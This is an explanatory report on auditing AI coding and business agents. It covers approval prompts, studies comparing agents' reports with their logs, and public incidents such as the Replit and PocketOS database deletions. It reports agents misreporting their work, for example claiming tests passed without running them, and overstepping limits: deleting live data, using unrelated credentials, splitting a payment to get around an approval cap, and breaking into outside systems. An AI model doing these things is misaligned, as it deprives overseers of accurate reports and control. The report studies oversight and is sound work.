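Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. In June, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress how badly people handle prompts.

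Most of the requests were probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove that people were careless. The planted test is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described this decline as approval fatigue.

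The evidence on approval prompts suggests that people come to check less. It does not show what experienced users do after they turn the prompts off. The testers were working on code that was not their own, and their checking declined within a session, not over months of use. The test also did not include people who watch a run without approving its steps.

People may reject plans more often than permission prompts because they prefer a different approach, not because they find errors. Still, a plan covers the whole job, while a permission prompt usually covers only part of it. In the refund example, a prompt that asked the team lead to approve £360 in two payments, with the first already made, would at least have given her something to object to.

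The February figures predate a change to the product. Since 14 August, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automated check by default, so users no longer have to choose to give up the prompts.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People who knew the subject well delegated more, with about 12 actions per message compared with about five for novices.

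In the refund example, the employee decided to refund the duplicate charges, and the agent decided to split the £360.

### Tool calls without their runs

Anthropic could follow Claude Code runs from start to finish because it owns the product, but it could not reliably tell which requests from other companies' agents belonged to the same run. A request usually includes some of the earlier conversation, which gave the model that classified the calls some context, but Anthropic could not reconstruct how single actions combined into longer sequences. It also could not see whether a person reviewed the result afterwards, or whether an action was real, such as whether anyone executed the financial trades that some calls placed.

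This limits audits as well as research. If a regulator asked Anthropic how often agents split a payment to stay under an approval limit, Anthropic would have to group the payments by run, which it cannot do reliably. Like an MCP server, a model provider may have a record of each call but not of which calls belong to the same run, so the company that operates the agent has to store a run identifier with each call.

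The averages are also a poor guide to office tools, because nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, while customer service, finance and sales each accounted for no more than a few per cent. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but the refund agent ends every job by emailing the customer, which is Anthropic's example of an irreversible action.

### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

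Most supervision comes after a run, so it relies heavily on the agent's own report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a run such reports cover, using an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls. To compare the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message, they reduced each to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and executing commands.

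The three sequences are P (plan), L (log) and R (report), and n( ) is the number of items in a sequence. LCS(A, B) is the length of the longest series of items that appears in both A and B in the same order, with gaps allowed. G is the list of actions that a language model produces when it tries to rebuild the log from the report alone.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ n(L)) | Share of the actions that the report leaves out |
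| Recoverability (F1) | 2 × matches ÷ (n(G) + n(L)) | How well the report alone allows a reader to rebuild the log |
| Divergence | 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ n(P) | Share of the plan that the agent did not carry out in the planned order |
| Repair | (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) ÷ n(R) | Above zero if the report fits the plan better than the log |

The number of matches for each action type is the smaller of its counts in G and L, and the total is the sum across all types.

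A variation on the Halden Cycles case shows how the measures work. Suppose the agent had planned to look up the charges, refund the duplicates, check the ledger and email the customer. Its seven tool calls are the same as before: two look-ups, four refund orders (one blocked, one timed out and two successful) and an email. It never checks the ledger, but it reports: "I refunded the duplicates, checked the ledger and emailed the customer." With three action types suited to billing, the sequences are:

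- **P:** look-up, refund, look-up, email
- **L:** look-up, look-up, refund, refund, refund, refund, email
- **R:** refund, look-up, email

Each claim can match at most one action. The refund and email claims each match one, and the ledger claim matches none, so omission is 1 − 2 ÷ 7, or 0.71. A reader with only the report would list one refund, one look-up and one email. All three types occur in the log, so F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 0.6. The agent carried out three of the four planned steps in order, so divergence is 0.25. All three reported steps appear in order in the plan, but only two appear in order in the log, so repair is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

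The example also shows a weakness in recoverability. The measure counts the imaginary ledger check as a match because it compares only types, and the log contains other look-ups.

### Short reports and what they omit

Across 5,115 sessions, the average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. When the model rebuilt the logs from the reports alone, its mean F1 score per session was 0.202 and its median was 0.143.

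Most of this omission is unavoidable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, a typical report could refer to at most 4 of 59 actions, or about 7%. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log, and nobody would want to read it. The measure also gives a repeated file search the same weight as a payment. A low score therefore does not show that a report left out anything the reader needed, and a report on the Halden Cycles run could score well while omitting the blocked refund.

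More worryingly, reports were no fuller when the work had gone badly. The omission rate was slightly higher, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reader therefore cannot assume that a brief, tidy report means the run was simple.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often departed from their plans, abandoning 27.7% of the stated steps on average. These departures did no visible harm, since developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards. The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the score rose by about 0.08 for each additional 0.1 of divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when an agent leaves its plan, its report drifts back towards the plan.

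Part of this result follows from the formulas. If divergence is zero, the log contains the entire plan in order. Any series of reported steps that appears in the plan must then also appear in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence times n(P) ÷ n(R). This ceiling rises with divergence whatever the agent writes, and the researchers' adjustment for the lengths of the three sequences does not remove it.

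The ceiling only limits how high scores can go, so it cannot produce high scores by itself. In the sessions with the greatest divergence, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log, so some real drift is plausible. Comparing each plan and log with a report from an unrelated session would show how much of the trend comes from the formulas alone.

If the drift is real, it undermines one of the shortcuts developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues, which was to treat the plan as a true account of the work. The report may agree with the plan because the model wrote it with the plan still in its prompt, so comparing the two could falsely reassure even a careful reader. Only the log can show whether the agent checked the ledger.

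### Claims that the log does not support

A report can omit most actions and still be true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also looked for unsupported claims. In one case, an agent reported "All tests pass" without having run any tests; every command in the log was a text search through the test files. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes (uploaded them to the project's shared copy), but the log contained only file reads, three edits and a status check.

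The researchers had hoped to measure how common such claims were. When simple text matching could not settle a claim, they used a language model to check whether any logged action supported it. To test the model, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its answers. They found support for 36 claims, while the model labeled 66 as supported, and the two agreed on only 55 of the 99.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Here, judges who accepted 36 and 66 of the 99 claims at random would agree 45.5% of the time. The actual agreement was 55.6%, so:

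kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The model's mistakes mostly favoured the agent. It accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected and rejected seven that they accepted. In the refund example, a judge this lenient might accept the agent's first billing query as the ledger check. This leniency does not undermine the finding on omissions, because it could only make reports appear to cover more of the log than they did.

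Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. One researcher compared each report with the records that preceded it, and another verified the result. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records established, and most of those contained more than one such claim.

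They also analysed 339 claims from sessions in which the agent conceded a point after the user challenged it, and found that 69.3% overstated success. The agent had often done real work and had real evidence, but the evidence was about something else. In one session, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done", although the change the user wanted was still unfinished. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. A refund agent could make the same kind of mistake by citing the success of its second refund order as proof that it had paid the customer only once.

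Fixing these problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases raised the average.

The research group Transluce reports a much lower figure in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. It used a language model to look for severe overselling and found it in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Overselling counted as severe only if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code being sent to live users. A wrong file count, which Yang and colleagues would treat as an unfaithful claim, would not normally qualify.

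In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for breakdowns that a developer had visibly objected to, and found 16,118. Inaccurate self-reporting by the agent played a part in 22.58% of them. In one, a developer asked the agent to verify item by item that a task was complete. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place, but the developer replied with an error from the feature the agent had just approved.

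| Source | What it counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with any false or unsupported claim | Two researchers | 37.24% of 435 reports |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Sessions with severe overselling | A language model | 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions |
| Tang and colleagues | Complaints that involved an inaccurate report | A language model, which researchers checked on samples | 22.58% of 16,118 complaints |

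The three results are compatible because each uses a different denominator and threshold. The first is the most relevant to an employee deciding whether to believe a report. The results are not independent, because all three studies drew wholly or partly on SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their conceded claims from Tang and colleagues' data.

Inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of user complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints of all kinds became less frequent relative to the number of user messages. This suggests that other faults, such as wrong diagnoses and broken code, declined faster than misreporting. It does not show that agents misreport their work more often than they used to.

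Vendors have begun to test their models for false claims of success. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's published assessments of its Claude 5 models score false claims of completion, and OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.6 lists overclaimed success among the misbehaviour it found in coding. Anthropic also acknowledges that its Opus 5 model can pass on a sub-agent's claims without verifying them, so an agent's report on work it delegated may be a summary of the sub-agent's own report.

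### What people did outside the log

Tang and colleagues could count only the failures that developers complained about. They missed developers who noticed a false claim and repaired the code without complaining, as well as those who believed the claim. The second group matters more for oversight, but its size can't be estimated from complaints. The study found that 91.49% of visible repairs followed an objection from the developer, but this finding is weaker than it sounds because the data included a failure only if a developer had objected.

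Logs also don't record what people read, understood or checked elsewhere. In the Halden Cycles log, 87 seconds pass between the approval prompt and the team lead's approval. She may have spent them comparing charges in the billing system, or she may have been on the phone and clicked as soon as she noticed the prompt. A company could record whether she opened the customer's account before approving, but it would have to ask or test her to find out whether she understood that £180 had already gone out.

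Agents probably report on billing and ticketing work much as they did in these studies, because the same models write the reports, but people may be less likely to discover the errors. In 90.50% of the complaints that Tang and colleagues collected, developers lost only effort or trust, and most of the remaining damage was to code, which they could usually repair. Only 11 cases were hard to reverse, and five of those affected systems outside the project. A refund agent works almost entirely on outside systems. The employee who asked for the Halden Cycles refund has no tests to run and may learn of a mistake only if the customer reports it, which a customer who received £540 instead of £360 may not do.

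## Incident reports: what could be established afterwards

Most of the failures in usage records wasted some of a developer's time or made them trust the agent less. Incident reports cover failures that destroyed or exposed something, and show how much a company, its customers and reporters could work out afterwards.

### 290 reports of mishandled files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents mishandling files on users' computers. Of these, 205 were public bug reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of software vulnerabilities. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations that an attack would work and 83 as flaws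 with no demonstrated effect.

The researchers first read 100 of the 290 reports themselves and defined labels for impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

The model contributed to 168 of the reported incidents, the harness to 218 and the user's review to 105. Each incident had about 1.7 of these contributing factors on average, so a search for a single cause will often fail.

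Two of the causes bear directly on audits. In 77 reports, the harness's rules covered its built-in tools but not general commands that could do the same thing. The Halden Cycles agent did something similar when it paid £180 twice after the harness blocked a £360 refund. In 28 reports, the user had given an instruction that later dropped out of the agent's working text, often through compaction. The user can truthfully say she forbade the action, even though the model no longer had her instruction when it acted. An auditor could discover this only if the harness had stored the prompt as it stood when the agent acted.

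### What a person approves when she approves a command

In 80 of the 105 reports that involve user review, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 a prompt showed the command but not its effect. Six reports involve both.

A command can be short because it only names a program to run. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in setup.py. That code might install a library, delete a folder or do both, and the approval prompt looks the same in each case. To know what she is approving, the user would have to read the file and any other files it runs, every time, because they may have changed.

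Long commands are also hard to judge because they can combine several steps. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a dense one-line script that checks that the file exists, edits it and searches the result. The user approves it and chooses not to be asked again about that editing command, so approving a one-word change also permits later edits.

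Company tools can avoid some of this. A refund command does one thing, so the prompt "Refund £180 to Halden Cycles?" shows the customer and the amount. If the agent could instead run a script called "month-end credits", the team lead would see only the script's name before approving it, and the script could pay anyone. The refund prompt still left out the £180 the agent had already paid, because a prompt built from one tool call shows only that call.

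### Five cases inside companies

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform that combines a coding agent with hosting and a database. A news account reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he spent nine days instructing the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code. When he returned, the agent had erased the database. It was working in the development environment, where programmers test changes, but it could also change the live data.

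The second case concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment. Amazon confirmed a brief interruption to one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro was using an engineer's role that had "broader permissions than expected".

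The fullest account concerns PocketOS, which sells booking and payment software to car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes a routine task that Cursor, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing in April 2026 in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request, using an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account.

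In the other two cases the agent only gave advice. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says that an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an agent analyse the question, and the agent posted a reply without permission. An employee acted on the advice, which for over two hours exposed company data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta has confirmed an incident, but the rest of the account is second-hand, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* presents it as an allegation. The second case was at Amazon, whose retail site had several outages in early 2026. Amazon says that in one of them an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

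These last two cases would look different from the first three in an access log. The engineers made the harmful changes themselves, with their own permissions, so the log would show their names and might contain no record of an agent.

### What the agents said about it

Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the database during a freeze. It said yes and listed what it had done, Tom's Hardware reported. It also told him he could not restore the data. LatestLY quotes his later post saying that the restore function worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

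Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent quoted the safety rules in its instructions and said that it had violated every one and had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The reply became famous as a confession, and Crane treats it as the agent "on the record, in writing".

Parts of the agent's reply can be checked. Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. A log could show whether the agent had looked up which environment the volume belonged to, but could not confirm that it "guessed". The agent wrote that explanation afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions against reading it as a real confession. Crane's account of the motive closely follows the agent's, and he cites no other source for it.

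Agents also usually don't admit the harm they cause, so people can't rely on them to report it. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, acknowledged the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%.

### Which records settled the cause

PocketOS is the clearest case because two parties with opposed interests published accounts that agree on the main facts. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request, the token's broad access and the immediate deletion. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but not those deleted by the route the agent used.

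The request carried a valid token, and Railway's system accepted it as it would have accepted one from an automated script. Nothing in either account suggests that the request identified an agent, so the link to Cursor came from Crane's side. A billing system has the same gap when an agent uses a shared service account, because the account does not identify which user or program made the request.

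Crane understandably overestimated the loss. Railway's documentation said wiping a volume deletes its backups, and more than 30 hours after the deletion the company still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He restored a three-month-old copy and spent a day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway kept separate disaster backups, and it later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. As in Lemkin's case, the first account of the damage was too pessimistic.

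The evidence that would establish what caused the Kiro incident is private. AWS wrote an internal report but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people for its account.

The retail outages show how a written record can change. An internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Fortune (2026) relays this and also quotes Amazon's rebuttal, in which "an agent" had drawn the bad advice from the wiki. The wording on Amazon's site is now "an AI tool". Neither edit proves that anyone hid anything, since a first draft may have been wrong. But an auditor who saw only the final texts would not know that the company had considered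 another explanation.

A company can also have the records and still not know what its agents did. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. The agents were being tested and trained and were not tools for employees, but the investigation that followed is the largest known attempt to work out from logs what agents had done. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that the company was still finding new cases in its logs two months later. By mid-September it had found roughly two dozen, according to a person briefed on the matter. On 25 September it announced that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A week later it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of material and had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to *OpenAI Alerts Over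 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

Outside researchers found many of the incidents before OpenAI did. In August, OpenAI itself discovered one that had taken place in June on an Australian government health data portal, and it told the government on 10 September. Nian and colleagues' measure of detection latency would miss most of that delay, because it stops counting when the violation is first visible in the record, even if nobody has read the record yet. Seetharaman and colleagues also note an earlier Reuters report that company lawyers discouraged investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI denies.

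### Agent, permissions or person

The parties to four of the five company cases have given competing explanations:

| Case | The company's explanation | The other explanation | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Its product let an agent in development delete live data | Lemkin: the agent ignored the freeze, then lied | Separate development and live databases, better restore functions, a planning-only mode |
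| Kiro | "User error": a misconfigured role | Unnamed employees: engineers let the agent work without intervention | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
| PocketOS | Railway: an over-powerful token and an old route with no delay | Crane: Cursor's safeguards and Railway's whole design | A 48-hour delay on all deletions |
| Amazon retail | A user error that its systems allowed to spread | A draft internal document: AI-assisted changes were a factor | Updated internal guidance |

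Amazon blames permissions, arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. Both are right, because the deletion required both a role that allowed it and something that chose to do it. A narrower role would have prevented the interruption, and so, probably, would an engineer who worked by hand and reconsidered before deleting a live environment. Amazon's argument shows that the permissions were a cause, but it does not rule out the agent's choice as another.

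Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked for authorisation that day, which is the fact that would help most. The company says only that Kiro asks by default. If the engineer approved a request, investigators would need to know what the prompt showed, whereas if someone had switched the prompts off, they would need to know who allowed that on a live system. An ordinary action log with an approval field, the kind of evidence that a responsibility chain requires, would show which happened. According to The Decoder, one senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable", which puts some of the blame on whoever set the rules. The newspaper's sources also described a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon says this claim is entirely false.

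Crane and Railway also disagree about permissions. Crane says that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get. The concession matters more than the dispute, because a safeguard that customers don't notice protects few of them. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own MCP server and writes that its fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, since the Halden Cycles agent had only four tools and still paid out £180 without approval.

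Each of these parties has interests to protect. Amazon sells Kiro, Railway wants agents to use its platform, and Crane was consulting lawyers. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, is the exception. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and an investigation into what had happened.

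The companies' fixes are better evidence of what they think went wrong than their statements are. Almost all the fixes limit what an agent can access, add a reviewer or make deletions reversible, and none changes the model. A company that connects an agent to billing could adopt the same measures in advance, for example by holding each refund for an hour before paying it.

### Which failures become public

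A failure becomes public only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and has a reason to publish it. PocketOS's loss of its database was easy to notice because customers were arriving at rental counters to collect cars and the staff had no record of their bookings. A refund agent that overpaid one customer in a hundred would be harder to notice.

The study of 290 reports has the same bias. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of its reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, excluding those where it is unknown whether the user noticed. People who never notice harm don't report it, so the true share must be lower. The 8% in which the affected user remained unaware were included only because security researchers reported them. The number of reports about a product also doesn't measure how safe it is. Claude Code has the most, with 97, but it may have more users or more who post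 on GitHub.

The reports also leave out runs that went well, so they can't be used to calculate the risk of any setting. Actions went through without review in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed in June 2026. These similar figures don't show that approving everything is about as safe as reading each prompt, because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, many probably don't mention the setting, and people may switch off prompts mainly for work where little can go wrong.

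The cases are good evidence that an agent can use a credential meant for something else, delete live data while it works on a test copy, or give advice that exposes data when an engineer follows it. None of the five companies' cases involved an agent that issued refunds or closed tickets. Such agents could have the same access problems, but their typical error would be a wrong amount or a misdirected email, which is much less likely to make the news than a missing database.

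## Fault-injection tests and benchmarks: which logs reveal the cause of a failure

After a real incident, investigators cannot check their conclusion against a known answer. Researchers address this by collecting failed runs and having experts mark the faulty step, or by planting a fault themselves and testing whether a log can be used to find it.

### Where an error appears and where it starts

Failure attribution means finding the step and component that caused a failed run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one of its examples, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but counted the eleventh film as part of the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*, which the table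 listed tenth. The team therefore answered "five" at step 19, when the correct answer was six. Someone who read only step 19 would see the wrong answer but not its cause, and someone who distrusted the source would wrongly blame step 12.

A conventional program usually stops with an error message where it fails. An agent can carry on, and the effect of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, according to the review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

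Suppose the billing service did pay Halden Cycles twice for charge 7741. The error would first appear in the billing ledger, after the run had closed. The last wrong statement in the log is the self-report, which gives the total as £360, but correcting it would not recover the money. The decisive step is entry 6, where the agent retried without checking. A billing service that rejected repeated orders would also have prevented the loss, but failure attribution cannot identify the service's design as the cause because the definition covers only steps in the run.

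### Early scores and current ones

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The paper tested three ways for a language model to investigate a failure: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step, or repeatedly halving it to narrow the search. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best method named the right step in 14.2% of cases. Models were better at naming the step when they read the log in small pieces, apparently because they struggled to find a detail in a long text.

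TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, consists of traces in which people marked every error. Models with long context windows did poorly on it too. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), three of the models in the first tests produced no results on the programming traces, which were too long for them.

Scores are now much higher, partly because models have improved. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) tested three models on raw logs from the larger part of Who&When. Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 46.4% of the logs, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in about 20%. The researchers then grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without changing the content. Opus 5 gained only two percentage points, but the other two rose to 48.4% and 45.2%. Most of their difficulty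 had come from the log's layout, which a company can easily change.

Tracing dependencies backwards helped further. Bakish and colleagues' system first draws a graph of the run, with an arrow wherever a later piece of work reused something from an earlier one in a way connected with the failure. Each arrow is labelled with the error it led to. A model starts at a suspicious point and follows the arrows back, moving the blame to the earlier step only if the raw log confirms that the later step's output contains that error. Opus 5 reached 55.2% with this method.

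DeFA also maps which steps used the output of earlier ones. It flags steps that may break the task's requirements, traces where each got its information and what later steps did with it, and asks a model to choose among these candidates. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between steps but kept the same candidates and evidence, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The three original methods, using the same model, reached between 17.9% and 31.5%.

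*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) adds results on customer-service tasks, the closest of these benchmarks to a company's internal tools.

| Failed runs | Source | Right step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | Bakish and colleagues | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | Bakish and colleagues | 29.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs with planted errors | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
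| τ²-Bench, customer service | *TRAJDEBUG* | 52.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | *TRAJDEBUG* | 24.4% |

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* avoids the problem of length on TRAIL by judging each recorded operation separately. Its method scores 0.82 and 0.86 on the benchmark's two parts for locating errors, and 0.62 and 0.64 for identifying both their location and type.

Failures are still much harder to locate in long runs. DeFA named the right step in only 17.2% of the longest Who&When runs, which had 33 to 130 steps, and the SWE-Bench Pro runs averaged about 120 steps. The highest scores come from easier tests. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of Who&When Pro because methods already solve nearly all of them. *AgentTrace* (2026) reports 94.9% accuracy on 550 of its own scenarios, but a random guess was right 9.1% of the time, which implies only about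 eleven candidates per scenario.

### A rule that never reads the log

A method can score high on some tests without diagnosing anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always blamed the last step, without reading anything, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. No other method tested on those sets did better.

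The rule works because of how the researchers labelled the runs. In most runs, the agent had given up and handed the customer to a person. No single step had ruined the task, so by convention the researchers put the label at the point where the agent gave up. To see how often a decisive step existed, Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs and looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found such a change in 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) by a small Llama model. On newer customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, the share was 63.3% in retail and 87.4% in telecoms, so it depends heavily on the agent and the task.

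They propose reporting a method's gain over the best such rule:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

Acc(f) is the accuracy of method f, A_pos is the accuracy of the best rule that uses only a step's position, and L is Acc(f) minus A_pos. In one of the airline sets, Bakish and colleagues' own method was right 53% of the time and the last-step rule 88%, so L was −0.35. Their method did beat the best position rules on Who&When. Those rules score about 16% on the automatically generated teams and 12% on the hand-built ones, and the method's gains over them were about 0.39 and 0.17.

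A failure may also have no single cause. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one marked error in 81.1% of 143 TRAIL traces, with an average of four. An auditor who asks for the cause of a bad refund run may therefore get only one of several reasonable answers.

Noticing that a run has failed is a separate problem from finding the cause. When asked whether each customer-service run had failed, a language model said yes for 99% of them. Success depended on the final state of the database, and a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one, so records such as the billing ledger would be a better place to look than the conversation. The best detector compared the agent's internal activity with that of successful runs. If one run in a hundred fails and the detector is set to flag 10% of good runs, only 6% of its alerts would be real.

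### What a harness loses between its stores

No method can trace a failure to a cause that the log doesn't contain. Shah and Kathrotia argue that many causes disappear when the harness moves information between four stores: the prompt, the session history, memory that lasts across sessions, and the outside systems the agent works on. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer and say what the harness should record for each.

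| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool result enters the prompt | The model treats text in a document as an order | Source, trust label and hash of the text |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules and memories | A written rule has no control behind it | Hashes of the rules and memories, and the control that enforces each rule |
| Compaction: a summary replaces older text | The summary drops a user's constraint | Constraints and identifiers before and after, and a link to the full text |
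| Memory write: the agent stores something for later | An unverified claim becomes a stored fact | Source, writer and the result of any check |
| Consolidation: the harness merges memories | A claim loses the limits on its use | Sources, level of authority and withdrawn entries |
| Action: the agent changes an outside system | The agent acts without permission | Tool, arguments, time, approval and how often the agent has used that approval |
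| Delegation: a sub-agent takes over part of the job | An error or an excessive permission passes on | Task, permissions and the result returned |
| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | Part of the abandoned state survives | Identifiers of everything restored |

Compaction, which shortens an agent's earlier text to save space, is the clearest case of information loss. Shah and Kathrotia cite the ConPACT test suite, in which summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average and agents usually did worse than with no compaction. The damage seems to come from rewriting the text rather than shortening it. In a separate study of programming tasks, replacing old tool results with placeholders saved space at lower cost than summarizing did, and the agents solved as many problems.

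The Halden Cycles employee might have added, "Don't email them until I've checked the amounts." If the job then grew long, the harness might compact the prompt into a summary that reads "refund the duplicates and notify the customer". The model would then send the email without having the instruction to wait. An ordinary action log would contain both the instruction and the email, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the agent disobeyed. Retraining or replacing the model would not solve the problem, but changing the harness might. The 28 incident reports in which an instruction dropped out of the agent's working text show that this happens in practice.

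The remedy is to pin constraints, meaning that the harness extracts them from the user's own messages before any outside text enters the prompt and keeps them in a separate list. After each compaction, a model checks whether every constraint survived. If one is missing, ordinary code then blocks or repairs the summary. Ordinary code can check whether a customer number appears in the new text, but a constraint may survive in different words, so checking it takes a model, which can make mistakes.

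Memory has a similar weakness. A note that a team lead once allowed Halden Cycles a refund above the limit could turn into "Halden Cycles may have refunds above the limit". Researchers call this authority collapse, and one study found it in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model it tested. Rollback can fail even less visibly. A model server caches text it has processed, and in 25 of 63 cases the cached remains of an abandoned attempt changed a later decision. The new request no longer contained the abandoned text, so an auditor who read the prompts would have found nothing wrong.

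### One record format, and one chain

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write the same kind of record at every transfer, with six groups of fields:

- the type of transfer, its step, session and time, and a hash of the previous record
- who or what acted, the person responsible, and the approval in force, with a count of its uses
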